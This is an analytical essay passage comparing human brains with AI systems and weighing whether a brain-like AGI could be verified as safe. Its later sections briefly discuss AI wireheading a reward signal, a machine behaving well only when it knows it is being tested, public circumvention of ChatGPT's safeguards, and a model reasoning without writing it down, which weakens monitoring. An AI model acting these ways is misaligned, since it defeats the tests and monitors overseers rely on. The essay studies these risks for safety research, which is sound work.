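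Signals in the brain also travel slowly. They move along axons, the fibres that connect neurons, at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels at 300 million. For two parts of a brain to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, they must be no more than 60 centimetres apart. With the same time limit, an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet.

Both limits come from the brain's material, so the fast emulation would escape them. The brain's size is limited mostly by evolution's constraints, since a bigger brain needs more food and a bigger skull. *Evolution of the human brain* argues that a brain's organisation and the time its signals take also limit how much it can do, so an engineer who simply added neurons might gain less than expected.

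Slowness may not have been much of a handicap to animals anyway. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, describes the puzzle that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their rhythms stayed at much the same frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles are the reason. The proteins that make muscles contract are similar in all mammals, so the brain's commands have to reach the muscles within similar periods of time. If that is right, a faster brain would have been little use to an animal that could not move any faster. This constraint does not apply to a machine that proves theorems, because it does not use muscles.

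### Ten bits a second

The best-known estimate of how slow people are comes from their behaviour. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculated that people perceive, think and act at a rate of about 10 bits a second. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For example, a fast typist copying English text types two words a second, and a word has about five characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

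2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The typist's fingers don't seem to limit the rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One champion studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the champion took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second, before starting to solve it. Zheng and Meister collected many such figures.

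| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking | 39 |

The senses take in far more information than a person acts on. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, over 100 million times the roughly 10 bits a second that a person acts on. Even a single neuron in the cortex, which fires only a few times a second, transmits about 10 bits a second.

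The figure of 10 bits a second is rough, as the lower rows of the table show, and it depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits a second when they count sounds and about 13 when they count words. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised a more serious objection in The New York Times (2024). He called Zheng and Meister's argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", but they leave out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and he said that including these would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second".

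Jiang's explanation makes both sides look reasonable. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides only a few times a second which face to turn next. Each turn also requires them to steady their grip, co-ordinate their muscles and correct the movement by touch, none of which is included in the estimate of 10 bits. The estimate is a fair measure of how quickly people make high-level choices, but a robot with human abilities would need this physical control as well.

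The measure also has little to do with intelligence. A photocopier that copies a 500-word page in one second would score 2,500 bits a second on the typist's task. People make choices slowly, but the rate doesn't measure how good those choices are, which is what an engineer would mostly care about. Zheng and Meister go too far when they conclude that machines will excel at every human task simply because computing power keeps doubling, since more speed doesn't by itself produce better choices.

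### One thing at a time

The emulation that ran a thousand times faster would make choices at about 10,000 bits a second, so the rate depends partly on what the brain is made of. But slow neurons can't be the whole explanation, because one neuron can carry as much information as the whole person. Zheng and Meister think the rate is low largely because people can pursue only one line of thought at a time, which would also be true of the emulation.

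People given two tasks at once have to wait before they can respond to the second, a delay called the psychological refractory period. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A guest at a party can pick out one conversation from the noise but can't follow the others at the same time, which Zheng and Meister call "a deplorable bug, not a feature". Under Hick's law, the time people need to make a choice rises linearly with the number of bits in it. At the 5 bits a second that people manage in such experiments, choosing among eight equally likely options takes about a fifth of a second longer than choosing among four.

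Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is also very small. *Artificial Stupidity* cites George Miller's estimate of seven items, give or take two, while Bostrom's figure is four or five. A whole familiar phrase can count as one item, but someone multiplying two four-digit numbers in their head soon runs out of room.

A shortage of storage doesn't seem to be the reason. Zheng and Meister calculate that the connections in a brain could hold up to about 50 terabytes. A person's genes supply less than one gigabyte, and a hundred years of learning at 10 bits a second, day and night, would add less than four. Other estimates of the brain's storage are much lower: Bostrom mentions one of about a billion bits, and *Evolution of the human brain* mentions one of 1.25 trillion bytes, which is 10,000 times as much. These figures partly measure different things, since a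 brain may have room for far more than it ever stores, but all of them leave plenty of room for an eighth item.

Zheng and Meister's explanation is that the first nervous systems steered simple sea creatures towards food. Such an animal could be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time, so it had no use for a brain that could follow several paths at once. They suggest that human thought inherited this machinery and works like movement through a space of ideas. Memory champions seem to use this when they memorise a list by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving an item at each stop.

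This is plausible, but so is the idea that thinking about one thing at a time has a benefit, such as preventing two plans from interfering with each other. Whatever the limit's evolutionary origin, a faithful copy of the brain will have it too if it is now part of how the brain organises thought. Of the brain's measured limits, this one therefore gives the capability claim the most support.

Engineers might still get around this limit easily. A hundred copies of one emulation could listen to a hundred conversations and then share what they heard. Bostrom points out that the first emulations could not swap memories directly, so they would have to share it by talking or writing. A hundred minds communicating this way would not be equivalent to one mind that knows a hundred things at once.

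### What the brain does on 20 watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, can draw 700 watts, about 35 times as much.

Some of the brain's signalling uses very little energy. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, Simon Laughlin and colleagues found that a blowfly's visual system uses about 5 × 10^−14 joules per bit, the energy from about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the chemical that powers cells. The physical minimum per bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At human body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the fly uses roughly 17 million times the minimum. *Brain activity and cognition* still considered this much more efficient than the computers of its day. The figure is for one insect's vision, and the energy used per bit varies with the type of neuron and the task.

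The brain also avoids sending signals it doesn't need. The human retina compresses what it sees at least tenfold before sending it down the optic nerve. Zheng and Meister found little sign of wasteful duplication either. Just one retinal neuron of each type covers each point in a primate's field of vision, with very little overlap. They also point out that a single fibre in the optic nerve can signal an event to within a millisecond, whereas Bostrom assumed that neurons are so unreliable that a brain needs several of them to do the work of one good component. Because the brain lacks spares, a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of their field of vision.

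The wiring looks economical too, although the evidence is more indirect. A human brain contains more than 100,000 kilometres of connections, and larger brains need longer ones, which should delay signals. Jiang reports that Buzsáki, Nikos Logothetis and Wolf Singer suggest large brains make up for this with a small number of thick fibres, which carry signals faster. Thick fibres take up more room, so it makes sense to have only a few and use them for long distances.

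Most of this evidence is about the senses. If we count only the 10 bits a second of behaviour, a 20-watt brain uses 2 joules per bit, about 40 trillion times as much as the blowfly. This comparison is unfair, because the brain also uses that energy to see, keep the body upright and regulate its temperature. But Zheng and Meister found no good explanation of why the parts of the brain that make decisions need so many neurons. The brain may use energy efficiently for seeing but not for thinking, though nobody has measured the efficiency of thinking well enough to know.

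Low power use was essential for animals that were often short of food. An engineer with a data centre can use far more power if it gives better results, so the brain's low power use is a good reason to copy it in a small battery-powered robot but a weaker reason to copy it in a machine that designs drugs.

### How the brain might learn

When a network gives a wrong answer, some of its connections are more to blame than others, and it needs a rule for deciding which to change. Nearly all the leading AI systems use backpropagation. For each connection strength w, the rule works out how a small change in w would affect the error L, and then changes w in the direction that reduces the error:

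Δw = −α ∂L/∂w,

where α sets the size of the step. The calculation carries information about the error back through every layer of the network. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain does this, because a real connection seems to have information only about the neurons next to it.

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, proposed that the brain works in the opposite order, first changing the activity of its neurons until it fits the right answer, then changing the connections to make that activity permanent. They call this prospective configuration. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear, so it smells the salmon but hears nothing. It should learn not to expect the sound of water, but still expect to smell salmon.

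A small network shows the difference. The sight of the river is an input of 1 that activates a hidden unit, h, which predicts both sound and smell. All three connections have a strength of 1, so both predictions are 1. The correct values today are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

With α = 0.3, backpropagation reduces both connections on the path to sound from 1 to 0.7. The next prediction for sound is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is better. But the prediction for smell also depends on the first of these connections, so it falls to 0.7 even though it was correct.

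Prospective configuration holds the input and the right answers in place and lets h settle at the value that makes the total mismatch smallest. The mismatch, which researchers call energy, is

E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(0 − h)² + ½(1 − h)²,

and it is smallest when h = 2/3. The network now predicts 2/3 for both senses, which is too high for sound and too low for smell, so the rule weakens the connection to sound and strengthens the connection to smell. With α = 0.9, the first connection falls to 0.7, as before, while the connection to sound falls to 0.6 and the connection to smell rises to 1.2. The next predictions are 0.42 for sound and 0.84 for smell, both closer to the truth than backpropagation's.

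Song and colleagues measured this kind of side effect by comparing the direction the outputs moved with the direction they should have moved. A score of 1 means the two directions match. In the bear example, backpropagation scores 0.86 and prospective configuration 0.96. In larger networks, backpropagation's score dropped as the researchers added layers, while prospective configuration's stayed much higher.

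They then compared the two rules on tasks that resemble an animal's life more than most AI training does, and tuned the step size separately for each rule. Prospective configuration learned better when the network had to update after every example instead of averaging over a batch, and when it had only a few examples. It forgot less when training alternated between two sets of clothing pictures, and it adapted faster when the researchers kept changing which label went with which picture. It also did better on small colour photographs and on three standard tasks in which a program learns from rewards.

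The rule can also account for some results from experiments on people. In one, people chose repeatedly between two options, one of which was more likely to pay, and occasionally the better option became the worse one. Brain scans suggested that when an option failed to pay, people thought less of it and more of the option they had not chosen. A small network using prospective configuration did the same, but one using backpropagation did not.

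This is a good reason to take the theory seriously, but it does not show that brains use it. A scan shows the combined activity of many neurons and can't reveal the rule by which each connection changes. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a rival theory, a model of the cortex that can carry out something close to backpropagation. In this model, a weak error signal produces learning like backpropagation, while a strong one produces learning that aims for a target, so the two theories may be closer than they look.

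Brain-inspired rules have also had little success on large problems. Song and colleagues tested theirs in predictive coding networks, which have become a popular alternative to backpropagation. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) says the main challenge has been to make such rules work in networks of more than ten layers on large collections of pictures, let alone in language models. One obstacle, according to Mohammadi and Ororbia's *Error Highways* (2026), is that the learning signal fades as it moves away from the ends of the network, so the middle layers hardly change. They sent the output error directly to some of the middle layers and trained networks of up to 128 layers. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley had already reached that depth by a different method in *μPC* (2025). But both teams used simple tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits or items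 of clothing, which much shallower networks can also do well.

Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, reviewed the whole field and found that the largest systems still learn by backpropagation or something closely related to it. They attribute this partly to AI chips, which are very good at doing the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, as backpropagation requires, but much worse at many small, separate updates. Prospective configuration also has to let the network settle before each change, which takes a lot of computation on these chips. Song and colleagues think that analogue hardware, where physical components could do the settling, might make prospective configuration faster than backpropagation.

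Brain-inspired learning rules may therefore have failed to scale up because they are worse than backpropagation, or because they have had the wrong hardware and much less investment. They do have advantages in small networks, in the areas where people seem to learn better than machines. Backpropagation is still the better choice for an engineer who has to build something this year.

### What working machines show

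By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They could also finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters. These results support the third premise much better than a chess program that beats Magnus Carlsen does, because models of the same general kind can do all these things and many others. Most of these models are transformers, a type of network that "owes little to the brain", as Adam Marblestone wrote in the magazine Asterisk. An architecture quite unlike ours can therefore do better than people at a wide range of difficult intellectual work.

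People still have an advantage over machines in that they keep learning throughout their lives. According to Marblestone, no current AI can learn in a fully continuous way, and a model's store of knowledge is fixed once its training ends. A new employee who is told where the company keeps its contracts will still know days later, but a model needs either a note to look up or more training, which can damage what it already knows. Marblestone adds that many AI researchers think this limit won't matter, because a large enough model may already know enough.

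These systems may do well only because they learned from human work. A model that proves theorems has read an enormous amount of mathematics that originated with people. That doesn't count much against its design, since mathematicians also learn from other people's work and nobody thinks less of their brains for it. An engineer also has no reason to ignore a library that already exists. The dependence on human work is a stronger objection to the claim that the new architecture could replace the human one entirely, because nobody has shown that a population of such models could have developed mathematics from nothing, as people did.

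Engineers have also found parts of the brain worth copying. Marblestone gives the example of DeepMind's 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. It replayed its past experiences, much as the hippocampus does, and learned from the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got, which some of the brain's dopamine neurons also seem to signal. Zheng and Meister note that image-recognition networks also copied nature by repeating the same small circuit across the whole field of vision, as the retina does. But rats also have a hippocampus, dopamine and retinas, so these successes are little evidence that the human mind in particular is a good design.

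The machines use far more energy than people do. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, as much as a single H100 uses in seven months at full power. Training a model on 10,000 such chips for three months would take about 15,000 megawatt-hours, as much as 4,400 brains use in twenty years. But every person has to be educated from the beginning, while a company can train a model once and run any number of copies. If the model does the work of more than 4,400 people, training it may have taken less energy than educating them, although running the copies takes energy too.

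### Words heard and words read

Language models also need far more words than children do. A child who listened for two hours a day to speech at 160 words a minute, the recommended speed for narrating a presentation, would hear about 70 million words in ten years. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A trillion words is about 14,000 times as many as that child would hear. Even ten years of speech at that speed, day and night, would come to fewer than a billion words.

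If one counts everything a child perceives, the child gets more data than the machine. By Zheng and Meister's estimate, the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits a second. Over a year of twelve-hour days, that comes to about 1.6 × 10^15 bits, roughly 40 times the size of a trillion words stored as ordinary text. But Zheng and Meister argue that people take in only a tiny part of what reaches their eyes, and children born blind still learn to talk. So visual input can't be the main reason children need so few words.

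Another possibility is that children start with more built in, because the genome, though small, might include some very useful assumptions. In that case, evolution did part of the learning over hundreds of millions of years, and a fair comparison should take some account of that. Marblestone thinks the useful inheritance consists largely of innate rewards, which direct a child's attention to faces and voices. The brain may also have a better learning rule, as Song and colleagues' results with few examples suggest. An engineer would copy something different under each explanation.

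The ability to learn from less data matters more when data is scarce. Developers have had trillions of words to train language models on, so it has made little difference to them that a child needs fewer. But nobody has a trillion examples of a rare disease, or of a robot repairing an old boiler. A way of learning these from a thousandth of the data would be very valuable, even if it was slower and worse at everything else.

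### A fair contest

Working AI supports the third premise for engineers who have plenty of text and electricity. It doesn't show that the brain's algorithm is worse with equal resources, because nobody has compared the two that way. Researchers have sometimes controlled one resource. Zheng and Meister mention that StarCraft tournaments let programs play against people only if the programs act no faster than people can. A proper experiment would control the other resources too.

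The researchers would build two learning systems, one based on current language models and the other on the best available theory of the brain. Both would start untrained and receive the same recordings, in the same order, of what a group of children saw and heard. Both would get the same amount of energy, and their builders would get the same amount of time to adjust them. Every few months, the researchers would test both systems on a wide range of tasks, including some new to them, and compare them with the children. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with much more data and energy, because the brain-like system might be ahead after 70 million words, for instance, but far behind after a trillion.

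Two more versions would help explain the result. One would combine the current architecture with the brain-like learning rule, and the other would combine the brain-like architecture with backpropagation. Song and colleagues' experiments are a good model because their two networks made the same predictions whenever they had the same connection strengths, so any difference in performance came from how they learned. Choosing the hardware is harder because backpropagation would have an unfair advantage on ordinary AI chips. Each system would need a run on those chips and another on hardware designed for it, which may not exist yet for the brain-like system.

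The brain-like system would also be only as good as the theory behind it. If it lost to the other system but the children beat both, the researchers would learn that their theory of the brain was wrong or incomplete. The brain's own algorithm might still be the best of the three.

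## What a guarantee of Friendliness would require

The safety claim is about guarantees, so a machine's ability to prove theorems or design drugs does not settle it. The claim assumes that people could verify the Friendliness of some attainable alternative, but not of a machine built like a human mind. Whether this is true depends on how strong the guarantee has to be.

Engineers can offer assurances of different strengths. A mathematical proof shows that a system must behave in a certain way if stated assumptions hold. A quantified bound puts a ceiling on the chance of failure. A well-supported expectation is a judgement, based on experience and some understanding of the system, that it will probably behave well. Most trust between people rests on expectations of this kind. A lift may come with all three assurances. Its maker can prove that the control program never opens the doors between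 floors, assuming that the position sensors work. Tests may show that the cable has less than a one-in-a-million chance of snapping in a year. The caretaker, who has watched the lift run for twenty years, expects it to reach the fifth floor today.

Even a proof of safety depends on assumptions that may be wrong. A proof that a lift's doors are safe, for example, may assume that a sensor works. If the sensor breaks, the proof is still valid, but it no longer guarantees that the doors are safe. In the IEET essay, Goertzel suggested that "provably non-dangerous AGI" might mean an AGI whose safety follows from mathematical arguments together with assumptions that some responsible party considers reasonable. He wondered whether that party would be most of the world's scientists or the Singularity Institute.

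Yudkowsky wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would create zero risk, but he offered this as an ideal to imagine before considering tradeoffs. His requirements for a real one still excluded any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such solutions would fail in the long run.

### A mind without a written goal

Nobody can point to anything in a brain that defines its goals the way lines of code define checkmate in a chess engine. What a person wants depends on hunger, fear, affection, pride and habit, which often conflict and come from several systems that share parts. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, gives the example of moral concern about purity, which reuses some of the machinery of disgust. Someone who found that machinery in an AI copied from a brain would not know whether it would make the AI refuse rotten food, a corrupt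 deal or the company of foreigners.

Language models have this difficulty too. Their dispositions are spread over billions of connection strengths, and no line of code states what they are trying to do. Writing down a goal would not be enough either. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that a system may fail to adopt the goal its makers specified, even if they specified it correctly.

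One way this could happen is wireheading, which means taking control of one's own reward signal instead of doing what the signal is meant to encourage. The name recalls 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and found that the rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate themselves. Suppose a care robot learns by earning a point whenever a patient presses a button marked "satisfied". The robot's easiest way to earn points may be to hold the button down itself.

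Whether a clever robot would hold down the button depends on what it wants when it thinks of the plan. If it wants patients to be comfortable, holding down the button achieves nothing and deprives it of useful information, but if it wants points, this is an excellent way to get them. People seem to have motives of both kinds. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them falsely believe their children were safe, but plenty of people take drugs for pleasure they have done nothing to earn. A faithful copy of the human mind would presumably inherit this mixture, and if it ran on a computer, it might be able to reach its own reward signal much more easily than people can.

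### Goals that survive a redesign

An AGI that can rewrite its own program may change its goals by accident, but there is a reason to expect it to be careful. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) explains that almost any agent with a goal has an interest in keeping it, because a future version of the agent that still has the goal is more likely to achieve it. The review also mentions exceptions. For instance, an agent might give itself a new goal of always honouring contracts so that others would be willing to deal with it.

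The argument depends on the agent knowing what its goals are and foreseeing how a change will affect them. A human-like AGI might be unable to do either. If it reduced its anxiety to think more clearly, it might find that the same circuits had been making it care about other people's distress, and by then it might not mind having lost that concern.

Small risks also add up. If a machine redesigns itself a thousand times, and each redesign independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the machine's goals, the chance that the goals survive all thousand redesigns is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent.

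A machine could try to avoid this by making only changes it can prove are safe. But to build a cleverer successor that also acts only on proofs, it would have to trust that whatever the successor proves is true, because it can't check all the successor's proofs in advance. Kurt Gödel's work in logic implies that no consistent system of ordinary mathematics can prove that everything it proves is true. The machine could therefore fully trust only a successor that reasoned in a weaker system, and that successor would have to build a weaker one still. Everitt and colleagues report that a theory by Scott Garrabrant and others, which assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, avoids the obstacle. However, the theory describes an idealised reasoner and replaces proof with justified confidence. Everitt and colleagues still list the design of an agent that keeps pursuing its original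 goals among the main problems of AGI safety.

All of this applies whether or not the machine resembles a person. A human-like mind is at a disadvantage only if some other kind of mind has goals that are easier to separate from the rest of its machinery, so that it can, for example, improve its memory without changing its goals.

### Reading goals off behaviour

Inspectors who can't find a goal inside the machine can't work it out from the machine's behaviour alone either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is true even if the inspectors know what the machine would do in every possible situation.

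They describe an agent by two things. The reward function R gives a number for how much the agent wants to take each action in each situation. The planner p turns these wants into behaviour, and contains all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. The result is a policy π, a complete list of what the agent does in each situation:

p(R) = π.

An inspector who observes an agent's policy π cannot infer its reward function R from π alone. Any R is compatible with π, because the planner that turns R into π could be one that produces π whatever R is.

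Suppose a machine finds a wallet and returns it to its owner. At least three accounts fit.

| Account | Value of returning it | Value of keeping it | How the machine chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest value |
| Dishonest and anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Returns wallets whatever it wants |

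Watching the machine find more wallets would not help, because the inspector can extend each account to every choice the machine ever makes. The anti-rational account works for any agent. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

and the two minus signs cancel, much as the translations cancelled in Anderson's argument about mental images.

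When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length, so any account of a person is about as simple as its opposite. The indifferent account is also simple, since it needs little more than the policy itself. In a talk about the theorem, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which would mean that everyone has always made the best possible decision.

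Most people would prefer to explain a shopper's behaviour as a liking for chocolate combined with an anchoring bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this explanation contains more information than the behaviour does, because somebody has to decide which habits are mistakes. That decision is hard because paying more for chocolate when hungry reflects a preference and paying more after seeing a large number reflects a bias, yet the two look much the same formally.

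This part of the argument is less convincing than the part about minus signs. The sensible account of a person may be very complicated, but so is everything that person does in a lifetime, and the shortest program that produces all that behavior might do so through real wants and real mistakes. The minus signs would still be a problem, because they might make one account a few bits longer than its opposite, but which one is longer could depend on the programming language.

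The theorem still allows people to know what others want, and people judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, such as that others are at least roughly rational. Armstrong hopes that a machine given a few labelled examples of preferences and biases could then interpret psychology papers and novels, which contain many more. But he also describes a pessimistic case in which preferences and biases are so entangled in the brain that the machine makes mistakes as soon as it moves beyond the labelled examples.

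Stronger assumptions about how an agent chooses allow stronger conclusions about its preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), studies agents that choose poorly at first and improve. It proves that some methods can recover such an agent's preferences if its choices improve in particular ways, and that in other cases no method can offer a guarantee. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that experimenters may be able to identify people's preferences by changing their environment and observing how they respond. This works only if the experimenters already know roughly how people turn preferences into choices.

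Even an agent with a known goal and no biases can be unpredictable in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and whose goal is to help as many patients as possible. There are five equally common kinds of patient. Treatment A works for two of them and treatment B for three. The AI has learned this correctly, so it prescribes B. Two of the five kinds have healthy blood pressure, and A works for one of these and B for both.

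Now suppose that everyone starts taking a second drug, which gives them all healthy blood pressure. We cannot tell from the AI's record what it expects to happen to the three kinds of patient whose blood pressure has changed. It may believe that A will now work for anything from one to four of the five kinds, and B for anything from two to five. Two AIs that have behaved identically until now may therefore choose differently. An AI that expects A to work for four kinds and B for two will switch to A, while one that expects A to work for one and B for four will not. Bellot and colleagues show that in other cases observers can prove that a competent agent will avoid certain choices, which is a useful guarantee if those choices are the dangerous ones.

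These results apply to all agents, not just human-like ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem may be just as troublesome for AIs with a cleanly written goal. Somebody has to write that goal, and if the makers want the AI to learn what people value by watching them, they face the same problem with people that the inspector faced with the machine.

### Three million trials

Inspectors who have given up on finding the machine's goal could still test how often it does something terrible. If the chance of failure in each independent trial is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate above p with 95 per cent confidence, n has to be large enough that

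(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05,

which for small p means that n must be at least about 3/p. Ruling out a rate above one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a single failure. If there is one failure, it takes about 4.7 million.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The word "probably" is about right, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing that test.

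A rate of one disaster per million important decisions may also be too high. If a company runs 10,000 copies of an AGI and each makes 100 such decisions a day, that rate means one disaster a day on average.

Engineers can reduce the number of trials by combining safeguards. If two checks each miss one dangerous action in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will miss the same action only once in a million. Showing that one check misses no more than one in a thousand takes only about 3,000 trials. But two copies of the same mind would not be independent checks, because they would have the same blind spots and might sympathise with the same bad arguments.

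The greater difficulty is making the trials resemble the situations in which people will use the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI had people test ChatGPT for months before its release, yet the public found ways round its safeguards within a day. Circumstances also change; for example, other drivers may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A machine that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then, in which case even a billion successful trials would show very little about what it does afterwards.

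A human-like AGI would be easier to test than a human because its makers could start it from the same saved state 3 million times. But these tests would provide evidence only about that saved state. The AGI would change as it kept learning, and *Bounded Alignment* warns that experience could erase any "factory settings" for good behaviour. Its makers would therefore have to keep retesting it, for example after each year of work. An AI that stopped learning before its release would have less of this problem, but it would also be less useful.

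### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI, and that engineers need theory as well. They cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. What they propose for AI is a family of methods they call guaranteed safe AI, which has three components:

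- a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces a proof or a bound that others can audit.

A warehouse robot shows how the specification, world model and verifier fit together. The robot moves at 1.5 metres a second, takes a tenth of a second to notice a person and then half a second to brake steadily to a stop. The specification is that it must never hit anyone while it is moving. Because people are hard to predict, the world model allows them to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres a second, and the verifier has to cover every path they could take. In the worst case, the person walks 1.2 metres towards the robot before it stops, while it travels about 0.5 metres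 towards them. If the robot always brakes when someone comes within 2 metres, it will stop in time.

The guarantee is real but limited, because somebody might run, which the world model does not allow for, or the robot might knock a shelf onto them, which the specification does not forbid. Still, the calculation does not depend on what the robot wants. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the AI at the centre of such a system can remain completely uninterpretable, as long as the verifier can check what it does. An AI modelled on the human mind could therefore have a guarantee of safety in this kind of system, though the guarantee would cover its permitted actions and not its motives.

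In 2010, Goertzel raised objections to provable safety that also apply to this programme. Physicists sometimes revise the laws of physics, and a proof based on the old laws might then be worthless. More seriously, "safety" and "Friendliness" are vague, and nobody knows how to turn them into a precise goal. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that this is hard. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a definition of harm and a very detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice. The most ambitious specification that Dalrymple and colleagues describe would encode everything that humans might want in every context. A guarantee of Friendliness would seem to need such a specification, and nobody has anything close to one.

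Other sceptics think the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which would weaken the guarantee without making it misleading. They also argue that an AI can't be very dangerous unless it can make complicated plans that work, so if dangerous AI is possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI needs only one workable plan to do harm, whereas a guarantee has to cover every way it could do harm. Humans might also be unable to audit the AI's own model of the world. Their better reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so people can check them.

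Some people think mathematics rules out a guarantee of Friendliness. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. If we take a harmless program and add a final instruction to send a harmful message, the new program does harm exactly when the original would have stopped. A verifier that could always recognise harmful programs could therefore solve Turing's problem, so no such verifier can exist. In 1953 Henry Rice published a general version of this result, covering every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

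But these theorems are about verifiers that have to judge every possible program. An engineer can reject any program the verifier can't handle and build one it can. This is the best argument for the safety claim, because someone who designs a mind from scratch can give up some speed or ability to make it easier to verify, while someone who copies the brain has to take a design that wasn't selected for being easy to verify.

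For this argument to succeed, someone has to show that a mind can be both verifiable and generally intelligent. Goertzel thought his GOLEM design might lead to a provably safe AGI, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. This fits his suspicion that any practical general intelligence must be somewhat unpredictable. But a machine can be unpredictable without being unsafe, just as the people in the warehouse are unpredictable to the robot without being unsafe.

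Dalrymple and colleagues hoped in 2024 that AI would make proofs easier to produce. AI has since become very good at mathematics, so the verifier may be the easiest of the three components. But a proof that a system meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right.

### Reading the network

Engineers could also try to understand an AI's mechanisms well enough to identify its goals. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break neural networks down into understandable parts and explain how these produce behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Fully explaining a network's mechanisms had proven difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were working better, and Anthropic was using them to monitor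 its models, but they were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read only its output may miss more of that reasoning.

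Cammarata is more hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the apparent mess in networks came from fixable faults in older designs and from weak tools. In an early image-recognition network, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, they could make sense of 99 to 100 per cent. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. If it is right, engineers can make a network much easier to understand by changing its design, as the safety claim requires of alternatives to the human mind.

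Even so, understanding each neuron is far from a proof about the whole system. To prove that a game would never crash on the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, the chip's designers would have had to study the game too. The makers of a human-like AGI running on a computer could inspect it as fully as any other network, since they could record and alter every part of it. They might also need someone to label what they found, because a complete wiring diagram does not identify which parts are goals.

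### If every design fails

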